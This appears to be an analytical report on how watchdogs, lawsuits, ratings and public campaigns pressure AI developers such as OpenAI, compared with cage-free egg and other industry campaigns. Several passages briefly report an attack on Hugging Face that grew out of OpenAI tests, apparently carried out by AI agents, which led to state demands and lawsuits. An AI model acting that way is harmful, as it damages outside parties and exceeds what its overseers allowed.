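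Investors lose money if lawsuits or new rules make a developer less valuable. In June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach a trillion dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about its main legal risks. If a watchdog's complaint leads to an official investigation, investors may therefore learn about it even if they have never heard of the watchdog.

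Bad publicity may lower a company's share price. In 2003 Michael Rock found that American clothing and shoe companies lost an average of 0.82% of their market value, or about $70 million, after reports about sweatshops. The same percentage of a trillion-dollar company would be $8.2 billion. But the figure may not apply to AI companies, other studies of bad publicity have found no significant effect, and researchers tend to pick scandals that got a lot of attention.

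Insurers could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it. Directors usually want liability insurance before they join a board, and business customers may insist that a supplier has cover. A public record of broken promises would help an insurer decide what to charge. But insurance gives a developer little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to pay the claims.

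### Reporters, legislators and attorneys general

Reporters don't penalize a developer directly, but they tell everyone else what a watchdog found. They also ask the developer for a reply, and a false reply can get the company into trouble later. Reporters choose findings that make good stories, so a technical breach with no victim may get little coverage even when it matters.

Legislators can turn a watchdog's demand into a rule that binds every developer, but the penalty can still be too small to matter. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a minor expense for a company that hopes to be worth a trillion dollars.

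State attorneys general can ask for far more. They can use existing laws against deceptive business practices without waiting for a law about AI. Watchdogs can give them evidence of deception when a company's conduct does not match its promises.

In 2026 OpenAI faced a series of such cases. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Florida's attorney general announced the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI in June, alleging that it had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June as part of a multistate investigation. Alabama's attorney general issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) in August under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* reports that, after the attack on Hugging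 Face, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely. Eight states sued on 14 October. Texas sued under its own consumer protection law, as The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported later that month, and California and Oregon sued in November.

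These cases mostly concern harm to users or the attack on Hugging Face, and the attorneys general could have learned of both from the news. Oregon's lawsuit has a clearer link to a watchdog. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases, the chatbot offered no hotline, named professional or medical resource. The nonprofit published its rating of "unacceptable risk" on 7 October, and Oregon cited the tests in the lawsuit it filed on 17 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state is asking for at least $2.035 billion.

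Oregon might well have sued without those tests. Its complaint also describes the deaths of users and quotes Altman's remark that some young people rely on ChatGPT too much, and other states had already gone to court. Still, within six weeks of appearing on a nonprofit's website, the finding was part of a multibillion-dollar claim. A state can more easily take up a finding about children and a product that millions of people use than a disputed clause in a safety framework.

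### When does a company give in?

Economists call direct bargaining between activists and companies "private politics", to distinguish it from the public politics of elections and legislation. In a 2007 paper, David Baron and Daniel Diermeier treated a campaign as a demand with a threat of harm if the company refuses and a promise of a reward if it agrees. The company compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by agreeing.

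Johnston had come to a similar view while working on campaigns for farmed animals. He wrote on the forum that a company gives in when it expects holding out to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. He called this an oversimplification and said it was based on his own experience, not statistics, but he thought it explained most of the difference between campaigns that won and those that lost.

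Suppose a campaign has a 40% chance of costing a developer $50 million in lost contracts and staff, which is an expected cost of $20 million. If the campaigners ask for a testing programme that costs $10 million, the company saves money by agreeing. If they ask for a one-month delay that puts $1 billion of revenue at stake, the company will almost certainly refuse. Any chance above 2% of losing that revenue gives the delay a higher expected cost than the campaign.

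The calculation also depends on whether agreeing ends the pressure. If the company expects other critics to carry on, so that the risk falls only from 40% to 25%, agreeing saves it $7.5 million and the $10 million programme is no longer worth it. Johnston noted that a company may also fear that giving in will make it look like an easy target. Campaigners therefore need to be able to call off the pressure, which is hard when several independent groups are attacking the same company.

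Johnston worried that this reasoning would work badly for AI. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays perhaps 10 or 20% more for one ingredient, so its cost is limited. An AI developer that falls behind might lose its place in a market worth more than any loss a campaign could threaten. He recalled that Google, which had over 90% of the search market, went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing.

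The researcher he was talking to replied that if falling slightly behind is so expensive, a campaign that slows a company down by even a few months is a powerful threat. Johnston agreed, and said he had become much less certain of his view that campaigns could not cost companies enough. But the researcher's argument applies only to pressure that actually causes delay, such as a lawsuit that halts a release or the loss of an important research team, and most bad publicity leads to neither.

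### Thresholds and small targets

A campaign with a single ask usually gets all or nothing, so it matters how a group divides its strength. If granting the ask would cost a company $10 million, the company will refuse whether it expects the campaign to cost it $1 million or $9 million, but will agree if it expects to lose $11 million. A group that could impose $20 million in total would waste its strength by dividing it equally among four such companies, since each would face only $5 million. In practice, nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, so a stronger campaign is more likely to succeed but not certain to.

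This helps explain why Johnston started with Cognition. He thought larger targets take more resources to beat, and he described Cognition as far behind on safety and "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". A small company may lose a large part of its income when one customer leaves. Winning also brings in supporters and makes the next threat more believable.

One reader objected that Cognition was the wrong sort of company to target. It seemed to build its product on other developers' models, and the reader thought such firms would probably be bought or become irrelevant. The reader expected the most serious risks to come from the developers that train the underlying models and use them for their own research. Johnston said he basically agreed about which companies mattered more. When a small group starts with a company it can influence, that company may be one whose conduct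 hardly matters, and a win against a start-up is weak evidence of whether a much larger campaign would influence OpenAI or Google.

### How a company can make refusal cheaper

A developer that faces an expected loss of $20 million can fight the campaign instead of accepting the loss or paying for the testing programme. Suppose it spends $3 million on lawyers and public relations, which reduces the campaign's chance of success from 40% to 10%. Its expected loss falls to $5 million, so refusing the programme costs $8 million in total. That is less than the $10 million the programme would cost, so the campaign fails to get it adopted.

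A developer may risk even less by making a vague promise. Johnston found that food companies would readily say they were "committed to animal welfare" but were much more reluctant to sign up to a specific standard that could make them liable. He feared that AI developers would do the same, and he considered the promises they made at the White House in 2023 vague. One answer would be to rely on a trusted certifier. Before the research on chicken breeds had finished, animal groups persuaded food companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved. A developer could similarly promise to run every safety test that an independent body approved, and to publish the results, even if many of the tests did not exist yet.

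Companies can also dispute a critic's account. When California's attorney general sued over the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI cited its own technical report and an independent one it had commissioned. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, they show that a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator most wants to see.

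Companies can lobby to weaken a law before it passes. While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom's office suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI says it never opposed the bill and commented only to align it with other standards. Companies can fairly complain when several governments ask for the same information in different forms. But under OpenAI's proposal, developers that qualified this way would not have had to meet the state's own requirements, so watchdogs would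 have had less to check.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued the subpoenas in its court case with Elon Musk, to which the nonprofits were not parties. Musk had sued OpenAI the year before, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI had countersued.

Encode, which had three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI, which also sent one to Encode. Several of the nine requests, which TheZvi reproduces, concern possible links with Musk, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, or with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Musk had allegedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Others go much further, asking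 for the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with dates and amounts, and for all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance or SB 53.

OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project soon afterwards. Johnston was travelling when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that someone was at the door with a subpoena. He eventually received two subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organisation, both dated 12 August. OpenAI asked about every donor and requested everything the group had on the company's governance and structure, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston, still the group's only full-time employee, told The San Francisco Standard (*OpenAI targets another nonprofit in surging campaign against critics*, 2025) that if he had to produce the documents, "it could be my new job".

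OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary told reporters that the groups had avoided the question, and that their backers might own stakes worth billions of dollars in its competitors. The evidence for this was thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company suspected a link to Musk because the chair of another group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the firm explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Encode and The Midas Project said they had never received money from Musk.

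After Calvin described his experience publicly in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a longer defence. He said Encode's support for Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and that anyone who joins a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. He said requests for "all" documents were standard, and that lawyers on both sides would normally negotiate them down. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that he had heard this one called Calvin in advance. Kwon called The Midas Project one of several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed", that had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

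Calvin believed that OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate people trying to regulate it. Johnston pointed out that his group was 19 months old, had taken no part in the case and had publicly said that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed legal criticism of its subpoenas. Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court without joining the case. Page said nonprofits do this all the time and companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief had even included information about its funding. Three other subpoenaed groups, The Midas Project, LASST and Eko, had filed no such brief, but all of them had campaigned against the restructuring. Page accepted that OpenAI had a right to evidence about Musk, because it was suing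 him for harassment, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these were neither. Page had worked with several of the groups on an open letter against the restructuring, so he was not a neutral observer.

OpenAI's interest in Musk could justify asking whether he was funding its critics, but it is much harder to see why the company needed the names of all their other donors, or everything they had written about a bill in California. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he found it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests, which makes that explanation less convincing, although a company in the middle of a lawsuit may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

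#### What followed

Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objection. Kwon said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for gathering evidence was over. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

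The dispute also drew an objection from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He warned that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". The subpoenas had brought the critics far more attention than they usually got.

They did not stop the critics from working. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, and the following year The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. But the restructuring also went ahead, in October. Johnston suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork during the last weeks before state officials decided whether to allow the restructuring. He said the attempt had failed, but might have worked on someone less experienced or more easily frightened.

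The Midas Project did suffer one lasting consequence. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the dispute, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. In this case insurers penalised the watchdog, though they might one day charge careless developers more.

### Political money

The subpoenas went to particular critics, but political spending can weaken watchdogs' influence on legislation as a whole, because a politician who acts on their findings may then face a well-funded opponent. In 2025 technology investors and AI companies set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It soon raised more than $100 million, at least 4,000 times what The Midas Project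 spent in the months before its first funding appeal.

Leading the Future says it is answering a "vast force" that wants to slow down AI, deprive American workers of its benefits and create a patchwork of regulation. Its supporters may sincerely believe this, but the effect on a watchdog is much the same whether or not they do. A super PAC can be effective by defeating only a few candidates, because other legislators will notice and may decide that an AI safety bill is not worth the trouble.

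By 2026, watchdogs were also examining the groups behind this spending. In *The AI Lobby's Dirty Tricks*, Wright (2026) interviewed Johnston about Build American AI, an advocacy group on the industry's side. Topics included astroturfing (paying for a campaign that looks like a spontaneous public movement) and the role of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in funding the AI lobby. Johnston had his own quarrel with OpenAI, so these accusations need independent evidence. A company's political spending is also distinct from its executives' private donations, even if both pay for the same advertisements, so a company can truthfully say that it has given no money to a group its president supports.

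### Who will fund the critics?

Funders were already wary of adversarial work, and the subpoenas gave them more reason to worry. OpenAI had demanded the name of every donor to The Midas Project, with the date and amount of each gift. A donor who does business with an AI company, or hopes to work for one, might reasonably give elsewhere. A group that cannot buy insurance is even riskier to fund, because one lawsuit could use up its grants.

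Transparency about donors has value because a watchdog that secretly took money from a developer's competitor would deserve suspicion. But a group can tell the public that it takes no money from the industry without naming its donors to the company it criticises.

OpenAI's restructuring also created a potential source of money for other nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the subpoenas and the foundation's close ties to the company have unsettled people who run charities. Unlike most American foundations, the OpenAI Foundation does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, so it can choose whether and when to give. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant has reason to be careful about what it says about OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

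## What have campaigns and public ratings achieved in other industries?

Campaigns and public ratings have a longer record in other industries than in AI. Animal advocacy groups have won thousands of promises from food companies, and researchers have measured how factories, restaurants, surgeons and law schools respond to public criticism or grades.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal groups asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Cage-free hens can walk around, though often in a crowded barn for their whole lives, while hens in battery cages have too little room to spread their wings. Some groups offered companies friendly advice, while others, such as The Humane League, used petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refused. From 2015 to 2018, the groups won pledges from almost all the largest retailers, fast-food chains and food-service companies in America and Europe.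 *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) counts more than 2,750 companies worldwide that have made the pledge.

The Open Wing Alliance, a network of animal groups, checks every year what share of the cage-free egg promises that have come due were kept. In July 2025 the share was 92%, up from 89% a year earlier. The 2025 figure covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

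The groups that publish this figure also campaigned for the pledges, and they rely heavily on what companies tell them. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a cage-free pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. A small hotel group counts as much as a supermarket chain. The figure also leaves out companies with later deadlines, including several large American ones that had given themselves until 2025 or 2026.

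The cage-free share of American hens has risen less than companies' pledges implied. It grew from 5.7%, or just under 17 million hens, at the start of 2016 to 45.7% in August 2025, and was still just under 50% a year later. If every American company had kept its pledge, the share would have been between 62% and 80% by 2026. Thirty-one egg producers surveyed in about 2019 had predicted a shortfall, expecting on average that 43% of eggs would be cage-free in 2025. The share still rose eightfold in less than ten years, which is a very large change, but the 92% figure makes the promises look more reliable than they were.

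Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many of these campaigns, was worried about broken promises early on. Marriott and Burger King had postponed their pledges, and Disney and Hilton had only partly fulfilled theirs. More recently, The Humane League praised Hershey, Danone and Campbell's for going fully cage-free, but found that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies (*As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, 2026). The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline too, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In China, most companies that promised to go cage-free by 2025 have not done so, according to Mukha's *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (2026).

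The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised in 2016 to use only cage-free eggs by 2026, but now calls that deadline uncertain, partly because of bird flu. Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* gives reasons to doubt this explanation. Roughly 75% of the birds lost to the disease in recent years were caged, although only about 55% of chickens were, and McDonald's and Starbucks had gone fully cage-free by 2024. Cage-free eggs cost an average of only 1.6 cents more each. If large companies break promises that cost this little, they are probably no more likely to keep expensive ones.

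#### How much of the change did campaigners cause?

Open Philanthropy calculates that 150 million fewer hens live in cages in America, the European Union and Britain than ten years earlier. Campaigns against companies did not cause all of this decline, because California, Washington, Massachusetts and Oregon also passed laws against cages. People in those states eat nearly 18% of America's eggs.

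In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas, of the research group Rethink Priorities, guessed that 18% to 26% of American eggs would have been cage-free without any corporate campaigns. On that guess, the pledges account for roughly 20 to 28 percentage points of the 45.7% cage-free share in 2025. Their true contribution may be smaller, because other states, such as Colorado, have since required cage-free eggs.

The laws are hard to separate from the pledges because legislators and companies each want to know what the other is doing. A company that has already promised to go cage-free also has less reason to oppose a law that would make its competitors do the same.

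### What did the campaigns achieve per dollar?

Šimčikas also estimated what the campaigns achieved for their cost. For every dollar that animal groups spent between 2005 and 2018, he concluded, the pledges would affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. This covers both egg-laying hens and chickens raised for meat. For eggs, the calculation is:

hen-years per dollar = (hens covered × share of promises kept × years the effect lasts) ÷ cost

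He estimated that 240 to 390 million hens would otherwise have been caged, and that companies would keep 48% to 84% of their promises, measured by the hens affected. He expected the effect to last 4 to 36 years, with an average of 15, and estimated that the egg campaigns had cost $36 million to $84 million. Rough central values of 315 million hens, 66%, 15 years and $60 million give about 52 hen-years per dollar.

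Šimčikas wrote that most of these ranges are his own judgements. How long the effect lasts is the least certain, because nobody knows when a law or a change in public taste would have ended the use of cages anyway. He also wrote that most of his information about the campaigns came from people who worked on them or supported them, and who were likely to be optimistic.

The costs are incomplete too. Šimčikas left out future spending to make companies keep their pledges, although one large animal group says follow-up accounts for half the cost of a pledge. Adding an equal amount for enforcement would halve the result. He also left out about $25.7 million spent on ballot measures in California and Massachusetts, one of which may have helped persuade McDonald's to make its pledge.

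Later campaigns probably achieved less per dollar, because the first ones could choose the easiest targets. In a more detailed estimate that he could not publish, Šimčikas found that chicken welfare reforms affected 65 years of chicken life per dollar in 2019 and 2020, and were about 2.5 times as cost-effective from 2016 to 2018. Even with very pessimistic assumptions, his original estimate was more than one year of chicken life per dollar.

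Animal groups spent $54 million to $120 million on all these campaigns over fourteen years. Nobody had run a campaign on that scale against an AI developer, which makes it more plausible that The Midas Project's early results were weak because the group was small, as Johnston suggested.

### Boycotts, protests and share prices

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined corporate boycotts reported in major American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was larger if the company's reputation had already declined.

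Every boycott in this sample had reached a national newspaper, so the study cannot show how often ordinary boycotts succeed. Reporters may also write more about a boycott when they sense that the company is about to give in, in which case the company's weakness would partly explain the attention.

King and another sociologist, Sarah Soule, published a study in 2007 of protests against American companies that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. They measured each protest's effect by the company's abnormal return, which is the difference between how its shares performed and how they would normally have performed:

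abnormal return = actual return − expected return

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, protests lowered share prices by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, compared with how the shares would usually have moved with the market. This difference is called the abnormal return. If a company's shares usually move in step with the market, but rise 0.3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −0.7%. Most of the fall came on the day of the protest and the day after, and falls were larger when newspaper stories were longer.

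BYU News reports that the number of protesters made no difference and that boycotts did no more damage than other kinds of protest. Protests about the treatment of workers or consumers had more effect than protests about other issues. Protests in general had less effect on companies that the press had already covered heavily, perhaps because investors knew plenty about them from other sources. If the same is true today, investors would learn little from one more critical story about OpenAI.

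Editors give more space to serious misconduct, so the link between long stories and falling share prices may reflect investors' reaction to the misconduct rather than to the protest. A brief fall in the share price also does not show that the company changed its behavior.

Later research suggests that protest needs other conditions to succeed. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) compared campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s to find which combinations of conditions accompanied success, paying particular attention to well-known brands and the influence of third parties. Its results support the idea that protesters gain influence through politics and markets.

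Repeated pressure may also change how a company handles later demands. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* argues that companies repeatedly targeted by activists adopt defensive measures, such as a board committee on social responsibility or a public report, and then become more receptive to activists. The study followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and measured receptivity by how they handled shareholders' proposals on social issues. That measure is narrow, and *Keeping Up Appearances*, by McDonnell and King, found that companies under attack also do more to improve their image.

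Campaigns may have become somewhat less effective since these studies. In 2017 King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to wait out a boycott, because so many groups were targeting companies that the public could not pay attention to them all.

### Wages in Indonesian factories

*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, 2010) measured what workers earned, which is a more direct measure of success than share prices or promises. In the 1990s activists accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of buying from Indonesian factories that paid very low wages. Harrison and Scorse used the government's surveys of manufacturers to compare how wages at foreign-owned and exporting factories changed after the campaigns began, both in the industries and regions that activists had targeted and in others.

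The campaigns caused wages to rise much faster in the targeted factories. The study found no significant loss of jobs overall, but profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close.

Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage steeply at the time, partly under pressure from the American government. An early version of the study found that the minimum wage and the campaigns together raised unskilled workers' real pay at targeted factories by about 50%. The comparison with other factories helps to separate their effects. But famous exporters may have obeyed the minimum wage more closely than other companies because activists were watching them, in which case the campaigns worked partly by enforcing the law.

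### Public grades

Unlike a campaign, a rating leaves each company to decide what to do about its score. The best-known success began in January 1998, when Los Angeles County started putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows: A for at least 90 out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that a restaurant's revenue came to depend more on its hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

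For years this was among the strongest evidence that public grades protect people. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen even without grading. Other southern counties showed the same apparent benefit although they had not changed their grading. The hospital result is therefore not good evidence that grading reduced illness. Inspection scores did rise, but inspectors award them and may have become more lenient once a B could drive customers away.

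#### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things about a patient that the adjustment missed. Suppose the formula puts a patient's risk of dying at 10%, but the surgeon can tell it is closer to 20%. Operating might be right for the patient, but on average it would make the surgeon's record worse.

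*Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before, spending rose, and sicker patients had worse results. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. They studied only elderly heart attack patients in the first few years, so the cards may have done more good later or for other people.

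Jonathan Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) found a more encouraging effect in Pennsylvania, where surgeons improved when report cards showed them how they compared with their colleagues, even where doing so would not bring in more patients. He calculated that this response was four times as large as their response to profit. AI researchers may have similar professional pride, but a company's managers decide when to release a model, so any one researcher has much less control over a release than a surgeon has over an operation.

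#### Polluters and law schools

In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies that received environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advised socially responsible investors. They measured performance by the toxic emissions the companies reported to the government, which is a more demanding test than the rating itself because a company can sometimes raise its rating without becoming cleaner. Companies with poor ratings later reduced their emissions more than other companies did, especially if they could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from it.

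KLD had recently extended its ratings to many more companies, which made it possible to study companies that had done nothing to attract a rating. However, the companies with poor ratings still differed from the others in ways that might explain part of the improvement, and the companies reported their own emissions.

Law schools have changed their spending, admissions and hiring to raise their rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and staff about the rankings. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and sent glossy brochures to the people who voted on schools' reputations. Some admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores did not count toward the rankings, and others gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.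 The interviews show convincingly how the rankings changed people's decisions, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Institutions can also refuse to cooperate with the organisation that rates them. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard withdrew their law schools from the *U.S. News* rankings, and many other law schools followed. The magazine changed its method within months and relied more on public data, which it could collect without the schools' help.

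### Two ways to overestimate the effect

Campaigners choose their targets, and this can make campaigns look more effective than they are. Suppose 20 companies out of 100 would change under mild pressure. A campaigner who picked 25 at random would expect to win 5 times, or 20% of the time. One who knew the industry well might pick 25 that included 18 of the willing companies, and win 72% of the time. Only 2 of the remaining 75 companies would be willing to change, so campaigns against them shouldn't be expected to succeed at the same rate.

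The global cage-free pledges for which Šimčikas had estimates in 2019 covered about 67 million hens, and four German retailers accounted for some 40 million of them. These retailers did about half their business in Germany, where more than 90% of eggs were already cage-free. Campaigners had good reason to ask them first, but those pledges changed less than one might expect from the number of hens.

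Ratings create a different problem, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A company's score depends partly on its usual conduct and partly on luck, such as an accident in an otherwise good year. Companies with the worst scores have usually had bad luck as well as poor conduct, and their luck is likely to be closer to average next time. The expected second score is:

second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

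Here *r* is the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's. The calculation assumes that the average and spread of scores stay the same. If the average is 60 and *r* is 0.6, a company that scores 40 can expect to score 60 + 0.6 × (−20), or 48, the following year, a gain of 8 points without changing anything. If it scores 53, only the other 5 points of its gain could be the result of the rating.

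Comparing low scorers with similar companies that nobody rated would reveal most of this false improvement. A better method is to choose at random which companies to pressure. Laura Boudreau did this in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), an experiment with 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. A group of 29 international clothing companies and retailers pressed randomly chosen suppliers to follow a law on safety committees. The chosen factories complied better than the others and became slightly safer, with no loss of jobs, wages or productivity. This result deserves more trust than a typical campaigner's success rate, but the pressure came from the factories' customers, who have far more power over them than a watchdog has over an AI developer.

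### Do the same conditions hold for AI developers?

Cheap and simple demands seem to work best. Going cage-free costs a restaurant a little over a cent per egg, and the demand is easy to understand. Animal groups also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including slower-growing breeds, more space and third-party audits. Šimčikas expected companies to deliver only about 24% of what they had promised on chicken meat if campaigners stopped pressing them, compared with 48% to 84% for eggs. Asking an AI developer to publish a missing risk level is cheap and simple, like asking a restaurant to go cage-free. Asking it to delay a profitable model until the model passes several difficult tests is much closer to the meat commitment and costs far more.

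Outsiders need to be able to check whether a company has complied. County inspectors can walk into a restaurant, and the Indonesian government surveyed factories every year. Eggs are harder to check, especially the liquid egg that food manufacturers buy, and campaigners mostly accept what companies announce. In AI, outsiders could not confirm whether Google's Deep Think ran on a new model. They can easily check whether a company has published a document, but to check whether it has tested a model thoroughly, they need access to the model or to the company's records.

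Diners who see a C in a restaurant window can go to another restaurant, but chatbot users have no such grade to guide them. A business that has built its software around one developer's model also has to test a new model and rewrite parts of its system if it switches. Because shoppers knew little about how eggs were produced, hen welfare campaigners pressed supermarkets, which buy eggs in bulk and can specify how farmers produce them. Large business customers could play a similar role for AI by making safety tests a condition of their contracts.

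Animal groups made much the same demand of every large food company. Each new pledge gave farmers more reason to build cage-free barns, which made it easier for the next company to find cage-free eggs. Safety methods can spread among AI developers in a similar way, because a test that one company has published is easier for the others to adopt. But a company that delays on its own may fall behind its competitors, so watchdogs that ask for restraint need most of the leading developers to agree at about the same time.

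The biggest difference between food campaigns and AI campaigns may be how much time they have. American food companies typically gave themselves until 2025 or 2026 to keep promises they had made around 2016, and many still missed the deadline. Within seven months of 2026, The Midas Project made allegations about three successive OpenAI models. A campaign that takes ten years to change an AI company's practices would come too late for dozens of models. When Kroger misses its deadline, campaigners can keep pressing it, and success in 2028 would still help every hen its suppliers keep after that. But a safeguard against an AI catastrophe has to be in place before the dangerous model is in use.

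## Have AI safety scorecards changed what developers do?

Scorecards have led some AI developers to publish more about their models. There is much less evidence that they have changed how developers build, test or release those models. Most scorecards grade companies on what they publish, and a company can publish more about its safety work without doing more of it.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

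The best-documented scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many products. The Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, with one point for each yes. The questions cover whether the company has disclosed such things as the data and computing power used to build the model, its capabilities and risks, and the rules for using it. One stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is to encourage developers to share more information.

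In the first round, the team searched for public information about ten developers. Their average score was 37, and Meta scored highest, with 54. For the second round, in May 2024, the team kept the same questions but asked nineteen developers to answer them in written reports, and fourteen did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that the average had risen to 58. All eight developers scored in both rounds improved, by 19 points on average.

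Companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44. The other 7 points of the rise probably came from companies pointing out published information that the team had missed in 2023, and from changes in which companies were scored.

Companies disclosed the new information in reports they wrote for the Index or in documents they updated while answering the team, so much of the disclosure was due to the Index. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model and gained 50 points. OpenAI gained one point after explaining that it had withdrawn an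 inaccurate tool for detecting AI-generated content.

Some of the gains were less meaningful than they looked. Scores on the treatment of workers who prepare training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several developers said they used no outside workers for this. Scores on access to the training data itself fell from 20% to 7%. Developers told the team they were worried about lawsuits and trade secrets. Sometimes they did not have the information, or found it hard to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree to release it.

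#### A low score or a direct request?

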